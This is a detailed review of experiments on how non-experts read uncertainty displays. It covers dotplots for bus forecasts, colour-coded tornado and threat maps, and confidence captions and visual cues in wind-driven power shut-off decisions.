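Wu and colleagues then separated two reasons for a low score. A participant might not notice that one bus's forecast differs from another's, or might notice and still leave at the wrong time. To measure the second kind of loss, they replaced each choice with the best response to the forecasts that had prompted it. Scores rose a good deal, so participants had mostly told the forecasts apart and had lost more coins when using them to choose a departure time. People who saw the interval plot had the most trouble with this step, and advice about how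 much risk to accept might help them.

### Where dots gave no advantage

Other experiments have compared dots and densities outside transport. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* reports that in the study of conflicting sensor readings, people weighted the sensors better with either format than with intervals.

*Croissant Charts* (Fygenson, Bertini and Padilla, 2026), the most informative recent test, found both a large advantage for dots and a clear failure. In the experiment, 808 people saw pairs of normal distributions for the concentration of two substances in sea water. They said which substance was more likely to be at or below a certain level, or that neither was. One distribution always had a standard deviation of 5, and the other had 2, 3, 4 or 4.5. Half of the people saw the two distributions drawn with equal areas, and half saw them scaled to equal heights. *Impact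 of Vertical Scaling on Normal Probability Density Function Plots* (Fygenson and Padilla, 2024) had already shown that scaling density plots to equal heights leads to more wrong comparisons.

The new study confirmed this. Drawing density plots at equal heights cut the odds of a correct answer to between a quarter and a third of what they were with equal areas. It made little difference to 20-dot plots, since squashing a dotplot doesn't change the number of dots. With equal heights, the odds were about six times as high with dots as with densities when the other standard deviation was 2, ten times as high when it was 3, and four times as high when it was 4. The study's model implies that these ratios are only about a third as large with equal areas. Much of the advantage of dots therefore came from drawing density plots at equal heights, which designers can avoid, though this may be hard on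 a small screen.

When the standard deviations were 4.5 and 5, the dotplots gave the worst results, with either scaling. Suppose two buses have these standard deviations and the same mean arrival time of 20 minutes. The first has an 87% chance of coming within 25 minutes and the second 84%, but both dotplots have 17 of their 20 dots before minute 25, so a reader who counts correctly will see no difference. A reader comparing two density plots of equal area can still notice that one peak is slightly higher, and for this question the higher peak happens to indicate the right answer.

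People's descriptions of their strategies fit this explanation. Of those who saw dotplots, 68% mentioned counting, and few mentioned anything else. People who saw density plots described several strategies, most often comparing heights, and none appeared to count.

In pilot tests, dots also confused some people when they didn't line up with the value in the question. In the bus example, minute 8 falls in the middle of a column of four dots. Two of the dots belong before minute 8 and two after it, but a reader can't tell this from the column. *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a blog post by a co-author of the bus studies, describes a tension between the better decisions people make with dots and the impressions they form spontaneously.

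The paper's own design, the croissant chart, keeps the smooth curve of a density plot but cuts it into vertical slices of equal probability, with a dot in each. With equal heights, the 20-slice version gave better results than the density plot for every pair. It also did better than the dotplot for the closest pair, but worse for the others. These results all concern a single comparison of two normal distributions. Participants did not have to make any decisions, and a difference between 87% and 84% would rarely change when a rider leaves home.

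### Using the display every day

Kay and colleagues called for long-term field studies, as did Fernandes and colleagues two years later. The later experiment took ten minutes on average. Its participants saw the result at once and had the same payoffs for every bus, whereas a commuter may be going to a job interview one day and a café the next.

Many people who commented in the first study doubted that they could use the graphics while walking to a stop, and some felt that they would be compelled to count the dots. With time they might learn to glance at the shape and count only when a trip mattered. Five people feared that the graphics would make them responsible for their own mistakes, and one pointed out that currently a rider who misses a bus "can just blame the app". It is unclear whether a few missed buses would lead more riders to feel this way or to stop using the display.

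Everyday feedback is also slower and less informative than it was in the experiment. A commuter who accepts a 5% risk of missing each bus has about a one in five chance of catching all of the next 30. After a month like that, they might conclude that they have been leaving too early and start leaving later, even though their original choice was right.

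## Coloured threat levels and tornado probability maps

From 2002 to 2011, the US government announced the threat of terrorism using five colours, which rose in danger from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes a study by Mayhorn and colleagues (2004) in which 57.8% of participants ranked the colours in the wrong order. The other 42.2% ranked them correctly, compared with the less than 1% expected if everyone had guessed among the 120 possible orders. Even so, a colour scale communicates little without a key if most people can't put the colours in order.

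A tornado forecast, unlike a bus forecast, covers many places at once and so usually needs a map, which makes colour hard to avoid.

### Hue and lightness

The colours of the terror alert scale differed mainly in hue, the property that separates red from blue or green. Colours can also differ in lightness, from pale to dark, and in saturation, from greyish to vivid. Bisantz and colleagues (2009) compared these three properties and transparency on map overlays showing the chance of a thunderstorm. According to the same review, participants' rankings and ratings of the overlays closely followed the intended values for every property except hue.

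Readers can see that one red is darker than another, but they have to learn whether blue or green means more danger. The main exception is red, which several studies have found people take to mean the greatest risk. Even this may depend on culture. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, cite research in which Chinese participants considered orange the most hazardous colour.

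A traffic-light scale uses an order that most people know from the road, but its lightness doesn't follow that order because yellow is usually paler than both green and red. A scale that runs from pale yellow through orange to dark red avoids this problem because it darkens as the threat level rises.

Most people with colour-vision deficiency have trouble telling some reds from some greens. About 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent have this difficulty. If the red and green on a map are about equally light, these readers may confuse the most dangerous areas with the safest. On a scale that darkens steadily, they can still put the zones in order, and percentages printed on the zones would help them further.

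### Probability zones and the tornado outline

The US National Weather Service warns of a tornado by drawing an outline around the area at risk. The outline doesn't show how the chance of a tornado varies within it, which can be a good deal. Government researchers are developing maps that divide the area into zones by probability, and several experiments have compared coloured versions with the usual outline.

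In *Tornado Warning Trade-Offs*, Ash, Schumann and Bowser (2014) found that people judged the spread of tornado risk better with coloured zones than with an outline, whether the zones used several hues or one. Gulacsik and colleagues point out that the colours may not explain the improvement, because coloured zones also have boundaries, and contour lines alone might have worked as well.

The effect on protective action was less consistent. In *Effect of Providing the Uncertainty Information about a Tornado Occurrence*, Miran, Ling and colleagues recruited 50 people in public places in Akron, Ohio. Participants saw their own location as a dot on a map. Each coloured zone covered a 20-point range of tornado probability, and a key gave the percentages. Participants reported how concerned and afraid they were, and chose between ignoring the threat, following the news while preparing their home,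 and taking shelter immediately. Compared with the outline, the zones increased concern, fear and protective action where the chance of a tornado was above 60%, but responses were similar where it was below 40%.

Miran and colleagues found no significant difference between responses to zones in five colours and in five shades of red. A designer could therefore probably choose the shades of red, which are easier for people with colour-vision deficiency to put in order, without making the map much worse for everyone else. But the experiment excluded people with colour blindness, so it can't show how much the shades of red would help them.

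In a much larger experiment, 5,564 participants from across the United States managed imaginary airports and made 96 decisions about whether to close one. Closing meant losing revenue, and staying open risked a loss twice as large, so closing was right when the chance of a tornado was above 50%. *SSWR Grant Final Report NA12OAR4590118* (McPherson, Thomas and Klockow, 2015) describes the design, and a journal version, *Cartographic Design for Improved Decision Making*, followed in 2020.

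Participants saw a short outline, a long outline or one of four probability maps, three of them coloured. People with probability maps protected the airport more often than people with outlines when the tornado probability was above 50%, and less often when it was below 50%. Both differences were improvements under the task's payoffs. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* reports "little difference" in the lower range, but McPherson and colleagues found a significant difference there.

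The coloured maps mainly helped people avoid closing the airport unnecessarily. When a tornado struck, participants had closed the airport about equally often with every map. Needless closures were most common with the long outline, and the probability map without colour did little better than the outlines. At a 10% or 25% chance of a tornado, people closed the airport less often with red shading that faded out than with no colour. At 40%, they closed it even less often if the scale had begun to turn blue.

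People responded to an airport's distance from the storm as well as to the probability on the map. When the map showed a 40% chance for an airport, participants protected it 45% of the time if it was fairly close to the storm and 26% of the time if it was farther away. The probability already accounted for distance, so they were apparently counting distance twice.

### How low a chance justifies shelter

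McPherson and colleagues recommend that forecasters avoid cool colours on tornado maps, although blue led to better decisions in their experiment. The recommendation is sound because the airport's 50% threshold is too high for a family with a basement, who would lose only a few minutes by sheltering and could die if they didn't. If being caught outside is a hundred times as bad as sheltering, they should shelter at any chance above 1%, so a colour that makes 25% look safe is dangerous for them.

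The apparent benefit of a probability map also depends on where the forecaster draws the outline it replaces. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) reports two experiments with five probability formats, two of them coloured. When the outline enclosed places with a tornado chance of at least 10%, people made fewer correct shelter decisions with the probability formats than with the outline at low probabilities, more at high ones, and no more overall. When the outline was drawn at about 30%, decisions were better overall with the probability formats.

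People inside a warning outline have to guess how likely a tornado is. If they guess a middling chance, learning that it is 80% will alarm them and 20% will reassure them. This may explain why protective action rose mainly above 50% or 60% in the other experiments. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, a University of Oklahoma thesis, fits this explanation. Its probability display increased perceived threat in the most dangerous areas and reduced it farther out. Averaged over three exposures, people rated traditional warnings higher for likelihood and severity, and were more inclined to act on them.

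### Likelihood mistaken for severity

A scale with an obvious order can still mislead people about what it measures. Weather maps often use stronger colours for heavier rain or faster wind. In a 2001 experiment described in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, more saturated colours meant a greater probability of unusually wet or dry conditions. Most of the emergency managers and water specialists in the experiment thought these colours meant extremely high precipitation. People make the same deterministic construal error with temperature brackets and the hurricane cone.

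Gulacsik and colleagues measured the confusion in 489 psychology students at the University of Washington. Each student followed 40 simulated storms, with seven forecast updates per storm, and could spend points on shelter. The chance that a tornado would hit never exceeded 40%. One group saw the official terms "watch" and "warning". Another saw a green bar for a chance below 13%, yellow for 13–24% and orange for 25–40%, and knew only that warmer colours meant a higher likelihood. The remaining groups saw the numerical ranges, the ranges with the colours, or the exact percentage.

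The students rated how likely a hit was and how severe the damage would be. They knew every storm had the same wind speeds, so their severity ratings should not have changed.

| Format | Overestimate of a 25–40% chance (points out of 100) | Variation in severity ratings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Watch or warning | 34 | 15.4 |
| Colour | 42 | 18.5 |
| Colour and range | 34 | 16.0 |
| Range | 25 | 13.5 |
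| Exact percentage | 18 | 13.5 |

Severity ratings varied most with colour and tended to rise and fall with the likelihood ratings. They also varied with the exact percentage, so colour made an existing tendency worse. Outside the laboratory, confusing likelihood with severity could be dangerous. When a violent storm is unlikely to hit a town, residents who see green may conclude that it would do little damage even if it hit.

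Students answered by moving a marker along an unnumbered line from "impossible" to "certain". Even those who had just read the exact percentage placed it 18 points too high, so some of the error probably came from the line. The 24-point difference between answers given after seeing a colour and after reading the exact percentage is therefore better evidence of the effect of colour than the overestimates themselves.

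Some scales combine likelihood and severity on purpose. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, bases its yellow, amber and red warnings on both, so amber can mean that moderate disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, showed wind warnings to 550 people in London and in Yorkshire and the Humber. Among those who saw only the colour, average concern rose from 44 out of 100 for yellow to 54 for amber and 71 for red, but 26% were more concerned by yellow than by amber.

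Other participants also read a description of the likelihood and impact, and they distinguished between the two kinds of amber warning. They put the likelihood of strong wind at 60 out of 100 for the likely, moderate event and 51 for the unlikely, severe one. But they also expected the severe event to be slightly less severe (52 compared with 56), although the text described its impact as greater. A diagram that placed each warning on a grid of likelihood and impact raised both severity ratings without correcting their order.

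The description therefore left people less worried about the kind of storm that could do the most harm. Their concern averaged 46, compared with 54 among people who saw only the word "amber". Forecasters who want people to prepare for an unlikely disaster may have to explain what the wind could do in more detail than a label such as "high impact" gives.

### What a cut-off hides

Any scale with a few colours has to divide a continuous probability into groups. Suppose a hospital colours patients green if their risk of a complication is below 20%, amber from 20% to 50%, and red above that. A patient at 21% gets the same colour as one at 49%, whose risk is 28 percentage points higher, but a different colour from one at 19%, whose risk is only two points lower.

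Colour bands can also misrepresent changes in one patient's risk. A rise from 19% to 21% turns the display amber and may bring a nurse to the bedside, but a further rise to 49% leaves the colour unchanged. Near the 20% cut-off, the colour may also depend on chance. If the model's estimates have a standard error of 3 percentage points, a patient whose true risk is 19% will appear amber about 37% of the time.

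Grouping does no harm if the cut-off is where the best decision changes. Suppose a preventive drug is worth its side effects for patients with a risk above 30%. A cut-off at 30% would give their doctor everything needed for this decision, but the amber group, from 20% to 50%, mixes patients who should take the drug with patients who shouldn't. No single cut-off can suit everyone, because another patient may tolerate the drug better and benefit from it at 15%.

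Gulacsik and colleagues favoured the colour codes by matching each colour to the best choice in their task: green for staying, yellow for waiting for the next update, and orange for sheltering. Students could have made the best decisions available by sheltering only on orange. Instead, students shown colours sheltered in 36% of storms, compared with 26% for students shown exact percentages. Their choices were on average 5.8 points worse than the best available, compared with 4.1 for exact percentages.

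The number ranges used the same cut-offs, so they show the effect of grouping without colour. Students with ranges judged likelihood about as well as those with exact percentages, and the difference in decision quality (5.2 points compared with 4.1) could be due to chance. Adding colour to the ranges made students' estimates less accurate. In this task, colour did more harm than grouping, though the well-placed cut-offs would have hidden much of the harm that grouping can do.

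Students who saw no numbers may have overestimated so much because they assumed the three colours divided the scale from 0 to 100% into thirds, which would make orange mean at least 67%. Gulacsik and colleagues reject this explanation because the average rating for orange was only 61. But an average overestimate of 42 points, on top of a true chance of at least 25%, implies an average rating of at least 67. The reported rating and overestimate are inconsistent, so the explanation may still be right, though it can't be complete because students who saw the ranges beside the colours also overestimated. The researchers suggest that warm colours may arouse people and so make a bad outcome seem more likely.

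Words can create a similar step. In the airport experiment, some participants with outline maps also read that there was a "high chance" of a tornado if the probability was above 50%, or a "low chance" if it was below. At one location fairly close to the storm, these participants protected the airport 84% of the time when the label was "high chance", and 59% of the time when it was "low chance" and the probability was 40%. Participants without the labels couldn't tell these cases apart. The labels helped because closing the airport became worthwhile at the same 50% threshold. An airport manager with different costs would have received the same two labels and might have made worse decisions.

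Neither experiment compared a change in probability that crosses a cut-off with an equal change within a group. That comparison would show how differently people treat 19% and 21%, and whether they treat 21% and 49% alike.

The medical evidence is even less direct. Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021), in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, gave 1,300 UK residents a fictional genetic report for a woman with a variant of the *BRCA1* gene that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The report gave each risk as a range, such as "2 to 5 out of 8 women". Some participants also saw eight icons, with the uncertain part of the range shown in medium grey, shown as a gradient from black to grey, or marked by arrows. The three designs worked about equally well, and all three helped people remember how large the risk was.

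Recchia and colleagues also cite earlier studies of breast cancer risk in which icon arrays with three or more colours did worse than other formats. Those arrays used colours to show how successive amounts of risk added up. A red, amber or green label for a patient is much simpler, so it might not cause the same difficulty, but it would leave out more information.

### Decisions in a hurry

The best argument for colour is that it helps when people must decide quickly. In a series of wildfire experiments, 180 people made increasingly difficult decisions about a fire hazard and were paid according to how well they did. Each used either one of five kinds of map or a text that gave the zone's likelihood of burning, such as 80–100%. Under time pressure, people made better evacuation decisions with maps that used warmer colours for higher likelihoods.

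The two accounts of the results without time pressure differ. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* reports few differences between formats, while Gulacsik and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, write that text had the advantage. Neither gives a reason to prefer colour when people have time to read. The text described a zone rather than an exact probability, so the experiments compared two ways of labelling the same zones.

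Students with exact percentages made better decisions, although they took slightly longer to reach a final one, by about a third of an update beyond the ideal moment. Gulacsik and colleagues had thought that frequent updates might make numbers too demanding and colours necessary. The storms kept changing, but the students could take their time over each forecast, so the result may not apply to people who must decide quickly, such as someone driving through smoke.

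Faster decisions may also be more cautious than the risk warrants. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* describes a study of 81 people who lived near a volcano in New Zealand. Maps that combined hazards into zones from low to high increased perceived threat more than maps that outlined each hazard separately, and led to more risk-averse decisions under pressure. Eye tracking showed that people paid limited visual attention to the combined maps, perhaps because they understood them quickly or because they stopped looking once they had seen an alarming colour.

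### Trust in maps that show uncertainty

Students in the tornado study trusted forecasts least when they saw colours alone. They rated their trust after learning whether each tornado had hit, and it averaged 43 out of 100 with colours alone and 50 with the exact percentage. Gulacsik and colleagues suggest that students who saw only colours expected more hits than occurred and came to see the forecasts as false alarms. But students who saw colours with number ranges also expected too many hits, and their trust averaged 50. They may have accepted misses more easily because a range such as 25–40% made it clear that a tornado might not hit.

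People expect weather forecasts to be uncertain, but they may take a map of household types or drinking habits as plain fact. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* tested the effect of showing uncertainty on such maps. Each of the 161 American participants saw six maps, on which the size of a circle showed the value for each state. For 79 participants, the circles were also blurred to show low, moderate or high uncertainty. Participants rated how well 12 adjectives, such as "accurate", "reliable" and "honest", described each map.

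Blurring the circles reduced trust. The odds of a higher trust rating were 0.37 times those for plain maps, so if half of the ratings for plain maps reached a certain level, about 27% of the ratings for blurred maps would. People also trusted a map less when it showed more uncertainty. Compared with maps where most states had low uncertainty, the odds of a higher rating were 0.47 times as great when most states had moderate uncertainty and 0.32 times as great when most had high uncertainty.

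The evidence is too weak to call low uncertainty "trust-neutral", as the researchers do. Trust in the low-uncertainty maps did not differ significantly from trust in plain ones, but the estimated odds of trust were 0.61 times as great. That would reduce a 50% share to about 38%, and a study of this size could easily miss a real effect that large. In addition, nearly a third of the states on the "low" maps had moderate or high uncertainty.

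The fall in trust came mainly from lower ratings for adjectives about accuracy, such as "correct" and "error-free". Ratings for "fair" and "honest" did not change significantly. Readers apparently doubted the data without blaming the mapmaker, which is reasonable when a map shows that its figures are imprecise. The participants had no decision to make with the maps, so their ratings measure trust but not acceptance. Someone who rates a blurred map as less accurate may still use it, and may use it more sensibly than a reader who believes every circle on the plain map.

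## Wind forecasts with captions, colours and blur

The spread of a forecast covers only the uncertainty its model can calculate. Forecasters may have further doubts, perhaps because a region has few weather stations or the model leaves out something important, such as the season. Forecaster confidence is an expert's own judgement of how reliable a forecast is, given in addition to its numerical spread. Experts usually express it as a written caveat, such as "low confidence", without a number.

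When strong wind threatens a dry region, an electricity company may cut the power so that trees blown onto live lines can't start a fire. Companies do this only as a last resort because it leaves homes and public services without electricity. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) used this decision in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* to test how non-experts respond to forecaster confidence. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance and ran three experiments with about 920 participants in total.

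### When cutting the power pays

Participants played a grid operator in an area with high fire danger and decided whether to switch off a circuit in case the wind exceeded 50 mph (80 km/h). Each chart showed the wind speed over the past hour and the average forecast for the next hour, with a shaded band covering the middle 50% of the forecasts. Fygenson and colleagues call this band a confidence interval, but it is a prediction interval for the wind in one particular hour.

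A choice that turned out to be correct earned 5 cents. Switching off cost 2 cents, whatever the wind did, and leaving the power on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. If *p* is the chance of dangerous wind, the average payoffs in cents are

switching off: 5*p* − 2

leaving on: 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p*

The two are equal when 20*p* = 7, so switching off pays once the chance of dangerous wind exceeds 35%.

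| Chance of dangerous wind | Switching off (cents) | Leaving on (cents) | Advantage of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 5 | on, by 7 |
| 5% | −1.75 | 4.25 | on, by 6 |
| 25% | −0.75 | 1.25 | on, by 2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −2.5 | off, by 3 |
| 75% | 1.75 | −6.25 | off, by 8 |
| 95% | 2.75 | −9.25 | off, by 12 |

Participants knew the payoffs but not the 35% rule, and they learned their total bonus only at the end. The threshold is easy to miscalculate. Someone who compares the 2-cent cost with the 10-cent loss but forgets the 5-cent reward will set it at 20%, and will switch off the power at a 25% risk, when leaving it on would be better.

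People could also have made the best choice on every chart without calculating anything, by switching off whenever the 50% band rose above the 50 mph line. A quarter of the forecasts lie above the band's upper edge, so that edge just touches the line when the risk of winds above 50 mph is 25%.

### The effect of a low-confidence caption

In the first experiment, 296 people each saw 36 charts. A third of the charts had no caption, and the rest had a line of text below them that gave the forecasters' confidence in the prediction as low or high. The table shows how each caption changed the odds of switching off, calculated from the study's estimates. A value of 1 means the odds were the same as for a chart without a caption.

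| Chance of dangerous wind | Low-confidence caption | High-confidence caption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The low-confidence caption had clear effects at risks of 25%, 50% and 75%. At the 25% risk, for example, it would raise a 30% chance of switching off to about 44%. At the 75% risk, it would lower an 85% chance to about 77%.

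The high-confidence caption had a clear effect only at 95%, where most people switched off regardless of the caption. Perhaps people already assume that forecasters are confident in what they publish, so they learn little from a caption that confirms it.

### Why this is hesitation and not caution

When confidence was low, people switched off more often when the risk was too low to justify it and less often when the risk was high enough. Their decisions depended less on the forecast, which suggests that they were less sure what to do. Greater caution alone would have made them switch off more often at every level of risk.

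Some of this may have been sensible, because "low confidence" could mean that the wind is harder to predict than the band suggests, so the true spread is wider. If the forecasts are normally distributed, doubling the spread raises a 25% risk to 37%, because more of the distribution extends past the 50 mph line. In this example, switching off becomes the better choice once the true spread is more than about 1.75 times the one on the chart.

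A wider spread can't justify the change at the higher risks. Doubling the spread lowers a 75% risk only to 63% and leaves a 50% risk unchanged. Both are well above the 35% threshold, so people who thought the spread was wider than the band showed should still have switched off.

Participants might instead have ignored the forecast and relied on how often they thought dangerous wind occurred. Thinking it rare could justify leaving the power on at a stated risk of 50%, and thinking it common could justify switching it off at 25%, but no single belief justifies both in the same person. Different participants may have held different beliefs. Each person saw only two charts for each combination of caption and risk, so it is hard to tell whether individuals were inconsistent or two groups changed their decisions in opposite directions.

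The captions made decisions worse under the experiment's scoring, because the outcomes followed the percentages on the charts and, as far as the paper describes, had no link to the captions. The loss was small, at 0.2 to 0.7 cents per decision for changes of the size in the examples above. Someone who always made the best choice would have earned a bonus of about 93 cents on average for all 36 charts, and the median bonus was 88 cents.

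However, it would be unfair to call the participants' responses mistakes. Fygenson and colleagues tried to give people everything they needed for a rational decision, as Hullman, Kale and Hartline recommend, and they succeeded for the charts without captions. But they did not specify how much low confidence should change the stated probability, which they describe as an open question, so even an ideal participant could not have worked out the best response to the caption.

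Outside the laboratory, the consequences depend on why the forecasters have doubts. If their model tends to miss strong gusts, extra shut-offs at a stated risk of 25% could prevent fires. Fewer shut-offs at 75% are harder to defend, since leaving the power on would be the better choice only if the danger were less than half as likely as stated. Fygenson and colleagues recommend showing low confidence because it "can temper readers' decisions". In a fire-prone area, that could discourage readers from cutting the power when a shut-off is badly needed.

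### Icons beside the forecast

Forecasters may prefer a visual sign of low confidence to a caption, since people can take it in without reading. The second and third experiments compared text with colour, transparency and blur. This choice was guided by MacEachren and colleagues (2012), who found that people considered blur one of the most intuitive ways to show uncertainty, transparency moderately intuitive and hue much less so.

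In the second experiment, 314 people saw either the text alone or the text with an icon that was coloured, blurred or partly transparent. The coloured icon was red for low confidence, yellow for medium and green for high. The other icons were more blurred or more transparent when confidence was lower. Each person saw 24 charts in a single design.

With every design, responses to the text mostly followed the same pattern as in the first experiment. Low confidence generally led to more shut-offs than high confidence at a 25% risk and fewer at 50% and 75%. Results for medium confidence did not consistently differ from those for high confidence, so Fygenson and colleagues question whether a middle level is worth the extra complexity.

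The icons may have had little effect because they appeared alongside words, and people who understood the word "low" didn't need to work out what a red or blurred icon meant. Every group in the experiment also received some information about confidence, so the results can't show whether an icon is better than no information.

### Colour, transparency and fog on the band

The third experiment removed this help by applying the design to the forecast band itself. The instructions explained what each design meant, but readers had to judge the confidence level from the band's appearance. The comparison group was the text group from the second experiment.

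Colour and transparency were easy to apply, but a blurred edge makes a band look wider, so blur would have changed the apparent range of wind speeds as well as the confidence. The researchers therefore kept the edge sharp and surrounded the band with a blurred outline meant to suggest fog. The outline was light grey for high confidence, darker grey for medium and black for low.

The next table compares each design with text. It shows how much the odds of switching off rose when confidence was low rather than high. A value of 1 means they rose as much as with text, and 2 means they rose twice as much. The final column gives the range that probably contains the true value.

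| Design | Push towards switching off, relative to text | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Colour icon | 1.3 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| Blurred icon | 1.3 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| Transparent icon | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.9 |
| Colour on the band | 1.3 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| Transparency on the band | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Fog around the band | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.9 |

Only the transparent icon and the fog clearly differed from text. Fygenson and colleagues report that these two designs widened the gap in shut-offs between low and high confidence at risks of 5% and 25%, and narrowed it at 50% and 75%. Both results would follow if the designs led to more shut-offs when confidence was low. With text, low confidence already led to more shut-offs at a 25% risk, so a further increase widens the gap. At 75%, low confidence led to fewer shut-offs, so an increase brings them closer to the high-confidence level. The transparent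 icon and the fog therefore added some caution to the hesitation.

The researchers modelled each design as having the same effect at every level of risk. A model that allowed the effect to vary with risk made worse predictions, so there is no good evidence that it does vary.

The other four designs might also differ from text. The estimates for colour are compatible with an effect on decisions twice as strong as that of text, which would matter to an electricity company. Colour gave broadly similar results to text, but the estimates don't show that it can replace text without changing anyone's decision.

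### Low confidence mistaken for danger

Participants in these two experiments also rated how intuitively their design represented uncertainty and danger. They saw each design in its original order and in reverse.

People rated text as more intuitive for uncertainty than either the blurred or the transparent icon. The colour icon did about as well as text for uncertainty, and people thought it represented danger much better. The odds of a higher danger rating were more than five times as great for the colour icon as for text, and more than three times as great for colour on the band. With blurred and transparent icons, people found the reverse order more natural for danger, perhaps because a sharp, solid icon suggested a more serious threat.

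Red can therefore make the wind seem more dangerous when it only means that the forecasters are less sure. Green could falsely reassure people when they most need to act, because the traffic-light scheme also uses green when forecasters are highly confident that there is a 75% chance of dangerous wind. Colour did not clearly affect decisions in this way, but the participants had just learned what the colours meant. Someone who first saw the chart during an emergency might have only their experience of traffic lights to guide them.

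Fygenson and colleagues suggest red, yellow and green for forecasts of dangerous events because the colours emphasize danger. That emphasis makes sense if the colours show the danger, but it is a drawback if they show confidence.

People found the fog a much less intuitive sign of uncertainty than the blurred icon, and more suggestive of danger. Fygenson and colleagues suspect that a black outline looks solid and dire. The fog may also have interfered with the simple rule of switching off when the band crosses the line, because at a 25% risk the band only touches the 50 mph line but the fog around it extends past. The outline had the same width at every confidence level, but black fog is much easier to notice than pale grey.

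The ratings are only indirect evidence of what people were thinking during the task. Participants gave them after seeing 24 charts with an explanation of the design, and a direct question about danger may have suggested a connection they had not made before.

### Blankets for alpacas

Participants in an earlier experiment were cautious, whereas those in the wind experiments were hesitant. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, asked 90 people to decide whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru, where a cold spell had killed tens of thousands of the animals in 2016. Participants saw a quantile dotplot of the night's forecast low temperature. Blankets cost $1,000 from an imaginary budget, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000. With no reward for a correct choice, sending blankets was worthwhile once the chance of freezing exceeded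 one in six.

All the forecasts had a standard deviation of 2 °F, so the best rule was to send blankets when the average forecast was below about 33.9 °F. The researchers estimated the temperature at which each participant switched from sending blankets to withholding them, with a higher temperature meaning more caution.

Participants first saw 12 forecasts without captions and took slightly too much risk. They then saw 36 with captions stating a level of confidence. According to the instructions, confidence might be low because the forecast was for a remote area where scientists lacked information. People became more cautious as the stated confidence fell, and when it was low they were more cautious than the payoffs justified. Even when it was high, they were more cautious than they had been without captions. But the forecasts without captions always came first, so practice might explain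 part of that difference.

Participants also differed widely around the average. With a low-confidence caption rather than no caption, 46 of the 90 participants raised their switching temperature by 1 °F or less, 19 by 1 to 2 °F and 17 by more than 2 °F. The other eight either lowered it or gave responses too irregular for a useful estimate.

A second experiment, with another 90 people, also varied the spread of the forecasts. The best switching temperature rises from about 33.0 °F with a standard deviation of 1 °F to 34.9 °F with a standard deviation of 3 °F, because a wider spread makes freezing more likely at the same average. Participants adjusted in the same direction. The captions had a weaker effect than in the first experiment, and between 32% and 41% of people, depending on the spread, took more risk with a low-confidence caption than with no caption. Padilla and colleagues point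 out that the graphic showed the spread while only the text gave the confidence, so they can't tell whether people gave more weight to numerical uncertainty or to the picture.

People rated forecasts with low-confidence captions as the least trustworthy. The spread, which had the greater effect on their decisions, made hardly any difference to their trust ratings.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. The statistical model in the alpaca study allowed a caption to change the temperature at which people switched, but not to make the switch more gradual. If low confidence led people to send more blankets on mild nights and fewer on cold ones, the model would have captured only the net change. The choice of forecasts also made a finding of caution more likely. In the first experiment, the chance of freezing ranged from about 60% to below 1%, and for seven of the 12 forecasts it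 was too low to justify blankets, so hesitation would increase the number sent. None of the forecasts had a chance as high as 75%, the level at which low confidence clearly reduced shut-offs in the first wind experiment.

The reason given for low confidence may also have mattered. People who learn that scientists have never forecast for a remote area may imagine that the night could be much colder than expected. The alpaca results are consistent with the finding of hesitation but can't confirm it.

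### The stated level of the band

The percentage a band covers can affect caution more directly than a caption does. Fygenson and colleagues report that, in earlier work with a similar shut-off task, people made more cautious decisions with a 95% interval than with a 50% interval from the same forecast, even though the risk was the same.

A rule of switching off when the band crosses the line would have this effect. Only 2.5% of the forecasts lie above the upper edge of a 95% band, so people who use the rule will switch off at a 5% risk, which costs 6 cents more on average than leaving the power on. With a 50% band, they will leave the power on until the risk reaches 25%.

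The 50% band worked well here because of the payoffs and the risks chosen, but as with the percentages in the bus texts, no single level suits everyone. For the rule to match the 35% threshold exactly, the band would have to cover only the middle 30% of the forecasts, leaving 35% above it. A larger loss from fire would call for a wider band. If leaving the power on in dangerous wind cost 270 cents instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 2.5%, which the 95% band would match.

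Matzen, who co-authored the wind study, also led the research on the effect of the band. *Decisions in the Balance* (2026) reports four experiments, the first of which compared 15 graphics and five text formats. People's decisions depended mainly on how wide the display looked and whether any part of it crossed the critical line. Letting participants choose a display, or combine several, did not remove this effect.

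### How real grid operators differed

The fourth experiment tested professional grid operators with experience of real shut-offs. They were more cautious overall than the other participants, but the width of the display and its position relative to the line still influenced them.

The operators may have been more cautious because they applied the standards of their work, where a fire can destroy a town, to a task in which a fire cost a few cents. Switching off at a 25% risk is the wrong choice under the experiment's payoffs, but it might be the right one at work.

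Online participants can also be careless in ways that operators probably aren't. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making* (Matzen, Stites and colleagues, 2024), 192 people could view up to 20 possible wind forecasts, one at a time, before deciding whether to shut off a circuit. When extra forecasts were free, people usually viewed five or six. They viewed more when the risk was 25% or 50% than when the answer was obvious, and their shut-off rate rose sharply from 25% to 50% risk, as it should.

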